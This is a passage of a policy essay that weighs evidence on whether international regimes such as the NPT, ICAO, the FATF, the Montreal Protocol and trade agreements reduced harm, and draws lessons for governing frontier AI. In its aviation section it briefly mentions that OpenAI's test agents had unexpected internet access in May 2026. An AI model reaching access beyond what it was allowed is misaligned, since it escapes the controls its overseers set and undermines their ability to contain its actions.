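The apparent harm from the child-rights convention is partly inferred from worse ratings based on Amnesty International's reports. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human-rights monitors look harder and apply stricter standards over time, so a country's rating can stagnate or fall while its conduct improves. AI incident counts have a similar problem. And since almost every country has ratified the convention, researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison.

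### "No effect" does not mean that absence costs nothing

Even if these doubts are unfounded and most treaties do nothing, that would not show that the world loses little from lacking a regime in those areas. Tobacco is an example. Many national anti-smoking policies work, and the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty promotes them. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found that worldwide cigarette consumption was already falling, with no significant change in the rate of decline after the treaty was adopted. Countries without good tobacco policies still lose many lives, even though the treaty may have done little to spread those policies.

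In the net cost formula, the review concerns L₀ − L₁, the loss that the treaties removed. It gives no information about L₀, the loss without them, which could be enormous. It also doesn't cover regimes that governments have never agreed to, some of which might work much better. It counts a treaty as ineffective if members and non-members improved equally, even if the treaty caused both improvements. The evidence is also thin in some areas, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge: many treaties have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough.

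The review is still useful as a starting point for estimating L₁. Someone who predicts that an AI treaty without penalties would halve total losses is predicting that it would do far better than most of its predecessors, and should explain why.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and only nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has more than 190 signatories. Only North Korea has withdrawn. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear sites to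 IAEA inspectors.

Kennedy's forecast is an unreliable no-regime baseline, so the difference of 6 to 16 countries is not a sound estimate of the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a possibility, not making a central estimate, and he was arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time. Politicians who want an agreement have a reason to emphasise how bad things could get without one. The same caution applies to forecasts AI executives make while asking for regulation.

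A better baseline would have to show what each member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) wanted when it joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes countries that never wanted a bomb from those that did but joined because of pressure and incentives. In some other countries, one government joined willingly and a later one regretted it but stayed because leaving would have been too conspicuous. The treaty constrains only the countries that joined reluctantly or came to regret joining. Nobody can reliably identify them, because every member has a reason to claim that it never wanted a bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

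The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its observable circumstances. They then compared members with non-members that closely matched them on this estimate and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If membership caused the whole difference, it reduced the chance by 83% (the treaty's attributable fraction).

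Matching cannot account for secret intentions, which are especially important here. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and countries secretly determined to have a bomb pursue one in 20% of years, while other countries do so in 1%. If 30% of non-members but only 1% of members are secretly determined, non-members will pursue a bomb in 6.7% of years on average and members in 1.2%, almost exactly what Fuhrmann and Lupu found. So hidden intentions could explain the entire result, but only if secretly determined countries were thirty times as common among non-members as among members that looked similar on paper. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks likewise suggested that any omitted factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their finding.

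The study could also understate the treaty's effect. A country has less reason to build a bomb if its neighbours have promised not to, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Without the NPT, non-members might therefore have pursued nuclear weapons more often than they did.

### Alliances, coercion and lack of interest

Some historians and political scientists think countries held back from building nuclear weapons mostly for reasons other than treaties. West Germany and Japan needed their own bombs less because they had American protection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to restrain their allies. Other countries faced sanctions or attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Many more never wanted nuclear weapons and would have stayed without them under any rules.

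Alliances cannot be the whole explanation, because the treaty outlasted the Cold War. China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Coercion also works partly through the treaty, since governments need to know whom to threaten. IAEA inspections helped expose North Korea's and Iran's nuclear activities, and inspectors later verified what Libya had given up. A country that cheats under inspection risks being caught, though nobody can count the programmes this risk discouraged. As Simmons and Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a treaty can attract states that already intended to comply and still constrain its members.

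The inspections had serious gaps. After the Gulf War of 1991, coalition forces discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. Inspectors had mainly checked sites that governments declared. The IAEA then committed to looking for undeclared sites too. In 1997 it approved a stronger inspection agreement, which 133 countries had concluded by 2021, but the agency still largely missed the Syrian reactor.

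The evidence suggests that the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though how much is unclear, and that it did so because inspectors supplied information and powerful states acted on it. The treaty is an awkward precedent for people who want an AI agreement without the United States, because the two superpowers built it together after the Chinese nuclear test of 1964 alarmed them both. Its success is still not secure after more than half a century. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* warned that Iran was the member most likely to leave and that other countries would probably move closer to building weapons.

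### When a lesson carries over to AI

Whether a precedent is relevant to AI depends on how similar the two technologies are in the features that affect how easy rules are to agree on and enforce. The table scores civil aviation and nuclear technology on six of these features. A score of 2 means a close match with frontier AI, 1 a partial match and 0 a poor one. The scores are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several by a point.

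| Feature | Frontier AI | Civil aviation | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A few companies, mostly in two countries | 1: few makers of large airliners, but airlines almost everywhere | 1: two dominant states in the 1960s, dozens of able ones later |
| Visibility | Data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not | 0: flights and crashes are public | 1: large plants and traceable material, but some hidden sites |
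| Civilian value | Very high and hard to separate from military uses | 2: very high, with much shared technology | 1: high for electricity, but inspectors can distinguish weapons-grade material |
| Speed of change | New models every few months | 0: aircraft types fly for decades | 0: reactors and enrichment plants take years to build |
| Private ownership | Almost entirely private | 2: mostly companies | 0: mostly state programmes |
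| Substitutes | Older models suit many users, but not states that want to lead | 1: few for long journeys | 0: allies or conventional forces can replace a bomb |

Aviation scores 6 out of 12 and nuclear technology 3, but these totals matter less than the scores for the particular function being considered. Technical standards depend mostly on civilian value, private ownership and speed, where aviation scores 4 out of 6 and nuclear technology 1. A limit on dangerous capabilities depends more on visibility, speed and substitutes, where each scores only 1 out of 6, so neither is a good guide to whether such a limit would work.

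The number of actors a regime would have to reach may be small for training new frontier models and very large for using slightly older ones. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* cites Stanford's count of 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China, which suggests that an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the field. But once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that open models and more efficient techniques therefore make controls on computing power less effective.

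### The case for aviation

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flights. The Americans, who led in aircraft production, wanted open competition. The British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the two sides never really settled this dispute, and routes and landing rights were left to deals between pairs of countries. But the conference's technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences.

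The resulting Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which began work in 1947 and became a UN agency. Its standards now fill 19 technical annexes. National regulators write these standards into law and enforce them, so aircraft follow consistent rules across borders. Regroup Playbook recommends the same division for AI, with common safety rules in one forum and disputes about chips and exports elsewhere.

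In aviation, accident investigators look for causes separately from the courts that assign liability. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers report near misses without fear that their reports will be used against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. Similar protection for AI developers' reports might have encouraged OpenAI to tell outsiders in May 2026 that its test agents had unexpected internet access. It would be harder to apply to the Medicare breach, which might have been a crime.

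Shared procedures can also help in an emergency. When a fault disrupted American radar and radio links in November 2026, controllers safely landed more than 3,500 planes within four hours, while airlines cancelled or diverted international flights under standing protocols. No comparable procedures exist for a large AI failure.

Regroup Playbook credits the ICAO framework with helping to bring accident rates to historic lows, but does not test this claim. Engines, navigation and weather forecasts also improved, and airlines have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, so there are too few non-members for a useful comparison. Comparing members by how closely they follow ICAO standards is also difficult, because those that follow them closely are usually richer and have newer planes. National rules matter too. The United States restricts airlines from countries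 whose regulators fail to meet ICAO standards, and it has run its own confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976.

Aviation also posed an easier problem than an AI race does. An airline gains nothing by using different radio procedures from everyone else, so once governments had agreed on a standard, most had little reason to break it. In Armstrong's model of the AI race, a developer gains by cutting its precautions when its rivals keep theirs. Aviation is therefore good evidence that governments can reduce the problems caused by incompatible rules and share safety information while they compete, but weak evidence that they could agree to slow down.

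### The case for finance

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, proposed a different model in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, but thinks governments could create an international standards body within months. It would resemble the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 without a treaty, using a short paragraph in a summit declaration.

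The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, but does not inspect banks itself. It puts the worst performers on a blacklist and others with serious weaknesses on a "grey list". Members must apply stricter checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. Banks risk huge fines and the loss of access to dollars if they mishandle these transactions, so they often stop doing business in those countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

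Trager's AI body would similarly assess governments, not companies. Its standards might require independent safety tests and strict supervision of AI systems that build their successors, and ban models that pose serious biological risks. It would certify the countries that met them. Members could then refuse to buy AI services from uncertified countries, or to sell them chips, computing power and advanced models. Checking compliance would be fairly easy at first, because laws are public. Companies that supply computing power could provide data on what happened in practice, and leading developers could share information directly. The body could also move quickly, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

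In May, Fortune (2026) published a similar argument that nuclear arms control is the wrong analogy, because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify. Banks, like AI developers, are private companies that compete across borders, and none can contain their shared risks alone.

The FATF has clearly changed laws, but changing laws is not the same as reducing crime. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize and freeze less than 1% of illicit money flows. The FATF may still be working, since its rules might deter people from moving illicit money. But the estimate means that an AI body could persuade 200 jurisdictions to pass safety laws without much reducing the harm from AI. Hoffman's favourable results for finance treaties do not settle this either, since no treaty established the FATF.

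A more serious difficulty is leverage. The FATF's threat of a blacklist is powerful because banks everywhere need dollars and the United States supported the FATF from the start. Trager notes that other countries control essential parts of the AI supply chain, including Dutch chip-making machines, German optics and South Korean memory. But much of the pressure to restrict exports of the Dutch machines to China has come from Washington. If the United States itself failed to meet the standards, its allies would have to threaten their main source of frontier models and, in many cases, their military protector. Trager expects both Washington and Beijing to join, particularly if their trading partners do. If the two governments stay out, the body would mostly discipline countries that have no frontier developers.

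### The case that AI is worse placed than any precedent

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which have been the subject of successful agreements, and finds AI harder to govern on all eight dimensions it considers. AI has more strategic value, its civilian and military uses are harder to separate, and outsiders can hardly verify what developers are doing. States risk less damage to their reputations by building it, new developers can enter more easily, and it has no substitute. AI also develops faster, and economic and military interests both favour developing it. By Dasdan's index, coordination on transformative AI is orders of magnitude more difficult than on nuclear weapons or climate change.

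The argument about verification is the most persuasive. Software is harder to verify than missiles, which a government can count, because it is easy to copy and alter. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* expresses doubt that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or that Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. The speed of AI development adds to the problem, since an agreement's definition of a dangerous model may be out of date before the agreement comes into force.

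Other parts of the argument are weaker. New companies can easily build products on existing models, but few can afford to train a frontier one. Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. That shows how little such talks restrain countries fighting for survival, but most regimes operate between countries at peace. Technical change can also help inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that breakthroughs could make compliance easier to monitor, and that AI itself could become part of the verification. An agency would need enough technical experts to use these tools, and might have to offer them research as well as policing work to attract them.

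Dasdan's comparison is also mostly about restraint, on which both precedents score low in the table. It is much less informative about common tests or incident reports, which developers can adopt without giving up a lead. Even where Dasdan is right, the conclusion does not raise the cost of lacking a regime. A limit on AI development that governments could not verify would remove little of the loss, so the gross cost of lacking it would be small however dangerous the technology became.

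## Ozone and trade: two cases in which the world without a regime has been modelled

Researchers have tried to estimate what would happen without an international regime in two fields, ozone protection and trade. Both sets of estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what governments would do without a binding agreement, and other researchers have disputed those assumptions. A similar estimate for frontier AI would require the same kind of assumption, with much less data to support it.

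### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. The United States, which used nearly half of the world's CFCs, banned them as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. The European Community resisted regulation for years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

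The protocol originally required members to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, and added dozens of other chemicals. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, and rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, put the worldwide fall in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals at more than 95%. The protocol's effect depends on how much of this fall would have happened without it.

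### Simulating the world avoided

The best-known simulation comes from Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year, and ran a model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds affect one another. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

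In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell from a steady level to almost nothing between 2053 and 2058, because the air there had become cold enough for reactions like those that create the Antarctic hole. The modellers could predict this collapse from the chemistry, but not by extending the trend of earlier decades.

Newman and colleagues assumed that nobody would ever have regulated these chemicals, so their baseline leaves out even national laws like the American spray-can ban. This assumption becomes harder to believe as the simulation continues. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) thought it quite unlikely that governments would have let emissions grow until the middle of the century while evidence of the damage mounted.

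They therefore studied the years up to 2013. They ran a model twice using recorded winds and temperatures, once with observed emissions and once with 3% growth after 1987. The run with observed emissions closely matched satellite measurements. In the other run, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole had opened over the Arctic in 2011.

Researchers estimate the harm from ozone loss by calculating how much more UV radiation would reach the ground and then applying medical evidence on how radiation affects people. Chipperfield and colleagues found that sunburning radiation in 2011 would have been 8–12% higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14% higher in the United Kingdom. A 5% increase in this radiation is expected to raise the rates of the two most common skin cancers by about 15% and 8%, if people spend as much time in the sun as before.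 Cancers take decades to develop, so few of the extra cases would have appeared by 2013. An earlier study they cite estimated the benefit by 2030 at very roughly 2 million skin cancers avoided, or about 14% fewer cases a year.

Modelling longer periods produces far larger numbers. A UN Environment Programme panel reported a model of Americans born between 1890 and 2100 in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate change*. In the model, the protocol and its amendments prevent 432 million cases of the common skin cancers, 11 million melanomas and 2.3 million deaths. Many of these people have not been born yet, so the totals depend on the later decades of the simulation, where the assumption that emissions would have gone unchecked is weakest.

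Evidence on crops is more limited. In 1997 an assessment for Canada's environment ministry valued the damage avoided between 1987 and 2060 at $191 billion for farming, $238 billion for fisheries and $30 billion for materials such as plastics. It put the cost of compliance at $235 billion. On these figures, having no protocol would have a gross cost of $459 billion and a net cost of $224 billion, before counting any effect on health. The UN panel's 2021 update describes simulations of plants in general, in which stronger UV radiation stunts growth so much that vegetation holds 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100. That carbon would stay in the air and warm the planet by a further 0.5–1.0 °C. The panel warned that these estimates are very uncertain.

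Scientists can check part of this reasoning against measurements. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a later report by the panel, compares simulations with instrument readings from 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole. The trends in UV radiation from 1996 to 2018 were small, as the models had predicted for a world with the protocol. This is good evidence that the models handle ozone and radiation correctly, but it does not support the 3% growth rate, which is a claim about companies and governments.

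### Had countries already decided to cut?

Countries were cutting CFCs before the protocol obliged them to. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting alone and in its own interest. In the theory they used, a country that decides by itself how much to contribute to a shared benefit contributes more as it grows richer, and they found that pattern in the data. In a working-paper version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they report that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries' cuts. If they are right, the first version of the protocol mostly formalized cuts its members were already making.

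American motives fit this account. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the protocol's controls were worth to the United States, in 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US applies the controls alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| All members apply them | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

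The benefits are so large mainly because the agency put a high value on preventing skin-cancer deaths, which it projected as far ahead as 2165. Even if the benefits were a tenth of its estimate, the United States would have gained by acting alone. Sunstein concludes that the protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone gains from joint restraint but each does better by cheating. The protocol's value in the table also depends on the baseline. It was worth $3,554 billion to Americans compared with no controls anywhere, but $2,202 billion, or 38% less, compared with a world in which the United States acted alone.

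The evidence for voluntary cuts has a serious flaw. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had relied on a data set that filled many gaps in the emissions figures with estimates. These estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the UN, and Wagner argued that the method of filling gaps had helped to create the link between cuts and income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the data available at the time, and that governments were responding to those data. This is a reasonable defence of a study of what governments believed, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far emissions would have fallen without a treaty, since the ozone layer responds to actual emissions.

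The trend in world CFC production is also evidence against the idea that voluntary cuts would have been enough. After Molina and Rowland's warning, production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, as Americans gave up spray cans. By 1987 it had risen to 1,170,000 tonnes because of new uses and continued spray-can sales in Europe and Asia.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, built a different baseline from how CFC production varied with income in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when each government managed the problem by itself. Production per person rose with income until a country reached roughly $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Most of the world was far poorer than that, so its CFC production would have risen as incomes grew. Extending this pattern forward, they estimated that world production would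 have tripled in fifty years without the protocol.

Tripling in fifty years means growth of about 2.2% a year, a little below the 3% in the atmospheric simulations. The lower figure is better founded because it comes from observed behaviour, but it has biases in both directions. The strongest evidence of danger appeared only at the end of the period, so governments acting alone might later have done more than they did between 1976 and 1988. Some cuts in those final years, though, may have been preparation for the treaty, and counting them as voluntary makes the no-treaty world look better than it would have been.

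The protocol may also have made later voluntary action cheaper. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compares chemicals that could replace CFCs with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After governments signed the protocol, patents and research on the substitutes rose substantially relative to those on the other chemicals. American companies had already made progress on substitutes by 1986, so some would have existed anyway, probably later and at a higher price.

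### How much the baseline changes the answer

*The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) gives figures for testing different baselines. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the paper expresses all ozone-depleting emissions as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Measured this way, emissions fell from 9.4 billion tonnes in 1988 to 1.4 billion in 2010, with the last few years projected.

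They compared this with two imagined worlds. In the first, there was no protocol and emissions grew by 2–3% a year from 1987, reaching 15–18 billion tonnes in 2010. In the second, the danger also went unnoticed in 1974, and emissions of the main CFCs grew by 3–7% a year, so the total in 2010 was 24–76 billion tonnes. The gap between the second world and actual emissions reflects the combined effect of science, shoppers, national laws and the treaty. Crediting all of it to the treaty could exaggerate the treaty's effect more than fourfold.

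Even the first comparison assumes that voluntary cuts would have stopped in 1987. The next table starts from 1988 emissions and applies different yearly changes for 22 years. The last column subtracts the 1.4 billion tonnes that countries emitted under the protocol.

| Yearly change without a protocol | Emissions in 2010 (billion tonnes) | Reduction due to the protocol (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
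| 3% growth | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| 2% growth | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| No change | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 2% fall | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 5% fall | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The protocol's effect would be about half of what 3% growth implies if voluntary cuts had only stopped emissions from growing, and a tenth if they had reduced emissions by 5% a year. Rich countries would probably have continued to cut as the evidence grew stronger, while production rose in poorer ones. Growth in world emissions of between zero and 2% a year therefore seems the most plausible, which means the protocol had roughly half to four-fifths of the effect usually claimed for it.

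Velders and colleagues estimated that the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit in 2010, after allowing for side effects, was five to six times the reduction in greenhouse gases that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for in its first period. Even half of that benefit would have exceeded Kyoto's target, although the Montreal Protocol's negotiators were trying to prevent skin cancer.

### A world in which each country sets its own tariffs

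In trade, unlike ozone, a government can gain by acting selfishly, provided the others don't respond. Suppose a large country imports 100 machines at $10 each and imposes a 20% tariff. Foreign sellers lower their price to $9 to keep customers, so buyers pay $10.80 and imports fall to 80 machines. The government collects $144. Buyers lose $72, from the higher price and the machines they no longer buy, so the country as a whole gains $72. Foreign sellers lose $90. If the sellers' country then does the same, each country gains $72 on its imports and loses $90 on its exports, and both end up $18 worse off.

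Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, applied this logic to the world economy. The model divides the world into seven regions and 33 industries, starting from actual trade and tariffs in 2007. In the model, governments impose tariffs to push down the price of imports, as in the example, to shift profits to their own companies, and to favour industries with political influence. Ossa calculated each region's best tariffs given what the others charge, let all the regions adjust, and repeated this until none could do better by changing its own tariffs. The result is a Nash equilibrium, the concept Helm and Sprinz used for the no-regime end point of their effectiveness score.

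If one region sets the tariffs that are best for itself and nobody retaliates, those tariffs average 62%. According to Ossa's presentation of the results, that region's welfare rises by 1.9% on average and each other region's falls by 0.7%. In a full trade war, tariffs average 63% and every region loses welfare, by 2.9% on average. Further negotiations starting from actual tariffs could raise welfare by only 0.5%. Trade cooperation had therefore already secured most of what it could achieve, and the loss from a breakdown would be several times the gain from a new agreement. The welfare figures give extra weight to politically favoured industries, as governments do, so they are not quite changes in national income.

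In the first version of Ossa's work, from 2011, the gains from cooperation were 4.4% and trade-war tariffs averaged 63%. The published loss is a third lower for the same average tariff, so the difference must come from how the model converts tariffs into losses. That uncertainty is tolerable when deciding whether trade cooperation is worth having, because both figures are well above zero.

The method no longer needs much computing. The economist Ahmad Lashkaripour derived formulas for the cost of a global tariff war that take seconds to compute, where earlier techniques could take hours. The formulas require only trade and production shares, estimates of how strongly buyers in each industry respond to prices, and companies' markups over cost. Most of this data comes from customs offices and national statistics.

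### What happened in the 1930s

Ossa's trade war assumes that every country retaliates as far as is in its interest. The closest historical test began in June 1930, when the United States raised hundreds of tariffs through the Smoot-Hawley Act and no worldwide trade agreement existed to restrain it or its partners. Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2022), in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, assembled quarterly figures on trade between 99 countries. Many of America's partners protested at first and later retaliated. American exports to the countries that retaliated fell by 28–32%, and America's most important exports to those markets fell especially sharply.

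The Great Depression was also reducing trade everywhere, but comparing exports to retaliating countries with exports to other countries removes the part of the decline they shared. A retaliating country might still have had a deeper depression than the others, which is one reason the researchers also looked at individual products.

The effect on welfare was much smaller than the fall in exports suggests. In a summary of their work, Mitchener and colleagues estimate that the retaliating countries lost 8–16% of their gains from trade. For a country that trade had made 5% richer than it would have been in isolation, that loss would equal about 0.4–0.8% of income. The effect on American welfare was very small and could have been positive or negative. That is roughly what Ossa's results would suggest for a partial trade war, since in them the United States gains if nobody retaliates and loses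 if everybody does.

Actual tariffs also stayed below the model's. American duties averaged about 59% of the value of taxed imports in 1932, close to Ossa's figure, but most imports entered free, and the average over all of them was only about 20%. Governments apparently stop well short of the tariffs that would serve them best in theory. They also do not always retaliate. In 2018 the White House adviser Peter Navarro predicted that no country would retaliate against a market as large as America's. Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider (2021) used the 1930s to challenge that claim in *The ghost of Smoot-Hawley tells why America isn't too big to avoid retaliation*. China retaliated in 2018 and again in 2025, but the EU and Japan accepted deals in 2025 instead of retaliating. Ossa's 2.9% is best read as the cost of a complete breakdown, and a world without trade rules might be less hostile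 than that.

### Did joining the trade system raise trade?

Trade treaties did well in Hoffman and colleagues' review, yet economists have argued for two decades about the largest of them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Rose (2004), in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, compared members with outsiders using data on 175 countries over more than 50 years. The comparison used a "gravity" equation, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. In a simplified form:

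log(trade) = a + b × log(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c × log(distance) + d × (both are members)

The number d measures the effect of membership after allowing for size and distance. A d of 0.2, for example, would mean members trade about 22% more with each other than similar outsiders do. Rose tried many versions and found little evidence that members' trade differed from outsiders'.

Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, objected that Rose had counted many participants in GATT as outsiders. Colonies and newly independent states often had rights and duties under GATT without being formal members. For example, if taking part raises a country's trade by 40% and half of the supposed outsiders take part, the outsiders' average trade is 20% higher than it would be without GATT, and members appear to trade only 17% more than outsiders. After reclassifying these countries,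 Goldstein and colleagues found that the system had raised trade substantially.

In *The WTO Trade Effect*, Chang and Lee (2007) questioned the equation because its results depend on an assumed mathematical form. They instead matched pairs of countries with similar pairs that differed in membership, and reached the opposite conclusion to Rose's. They also calculated how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence membership to overturn their result.

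Like Hoffman and colleagues' review, these studies do not measure benefits that outsiders share. The United States, for example, gave China the same tariff rates as members from 1980, 21 years before China joined the WTO. Rose's result, even if correct, therefore does not contradict Ossa's. Joining an existing system might add little to one country's trade while the system's collapse would hurt everyone.

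### What an AI version would need

Modellers of ozone and trade could measure what the regime controls, knew how changes in it cause harm, and had records of what governments did without rules. For frontier AI, researchers have some of the measurements and some of the records, but they know almost nothing about how changes in what a regime would control cause harm.

| | Ozone | Trade | Frontier AI |
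|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Tonnes of each chemical | Tariffs and trade flows | Computing power, fairly well; safety effort, poorly |
| A known link to harm | Chemistry and medical evidence | Estimated responses to prices | None for serious harm |
| Behaviour without rules | 1976–88 | The 1930s | Since about 2023, but mostly unpublished |

Computing power is the nearest equivalent to tonnes of CFCs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. When growth is that fast, a small error in the assumed rate makes any baseline badly wrong within a few years. Assuming that CFCs grow by 3% a year instead of 2% raises the result by about a quarter after 22 years, while assuming that computing power quadruples every year instead of tripling raises it fourfold after five.

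The lack of a fixed link between computing power and harm is a bigger problem. A tonne of a given CFC destroys about as much ozone whoever releases it, but the same amount of computing power can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and better methods reduce how much a developer needs. A "world avoided" study of AI would therefore rest on a guess about harm that nobody could check the way scientists checked UV radiation at the 17 sites.

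Researchers are better placed to study behaviour without a regime, because governments now manage frontier AI separately, much as they managed CFCs before 1988. Researchers could record what developers do as it happens, whereas Swanson and Mason had to reconstruct such a record afterwards. However, an AI version of their study would cover far fewer than 30 countries and would need testing data that developers rarely publish.

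An estimate like Ossa's may already be possible for a narrower question, the cost of governments cutting one another off from chips and models. Trade statistics cover chips. Prices and traffic on services like OpenRouter show how readily users switch between models, which is the kind of response used in Lashkaripour's formulas. A modeller could then estimate what a cycle of restrictions and counter-restrictions would cost users and companies. Any benefit from the restrictions preventing attacks or accidents would have to be estimated separately.

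## Nuclear accidents, epidemics and bank failures under weak or missing rules

History provides real cases of nuclear accidents, epidemics and bank failures under weak or missing international rules, so researchers do not have to simulate a world without a regime. In each field, governments agreed on new rules soon after a crisis. Each crisis had several causes, so the weak or missing rules do not fully explain it, and the first new rules did not always address the most important cause.

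### Chernobyl

Before 1986 no worldwide treaty obliged a country to warn others about a nuclear accident, though weaker arrangements existed. The IAEA (1986) lists a 1963 Nordic agreement on emergency assistance and several later pacts in which European neighbours promised each other early notice. In January 1985 the agency published its voluntary *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). These advised neighbouring countries to tell each other "forthwith" about any release that might cross a border and affect safety, and to keep contact points open day and night. The Soviet Union was one of 19 countries that sent experts or observers to the drafting meetings.

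Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that radiation began to rise at some Swedish measuring stations on 27 April, but the alarm came only the next morning, when workers passing through the gate at the Forsmark nuclear plant set off monitors. The institute learned of the alarm at about 10 a.m. A defence laboratory then examined an air filter from Stockholm and concluded from the mixture of radioactive elements that a reactor had failed somewhere. Wind records pointed to the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. Sweden had a list of five suspect sites, including Chernobyl.

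The Swedish embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it, according to the Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*. They admitted it that evening, about 67 hours after the explosion. That delay was far shorter than the 83-day notification lag in the Medicare case, but fallout travels quickly. A warning on the first day would have reached Sweden about a day before the cloud did.

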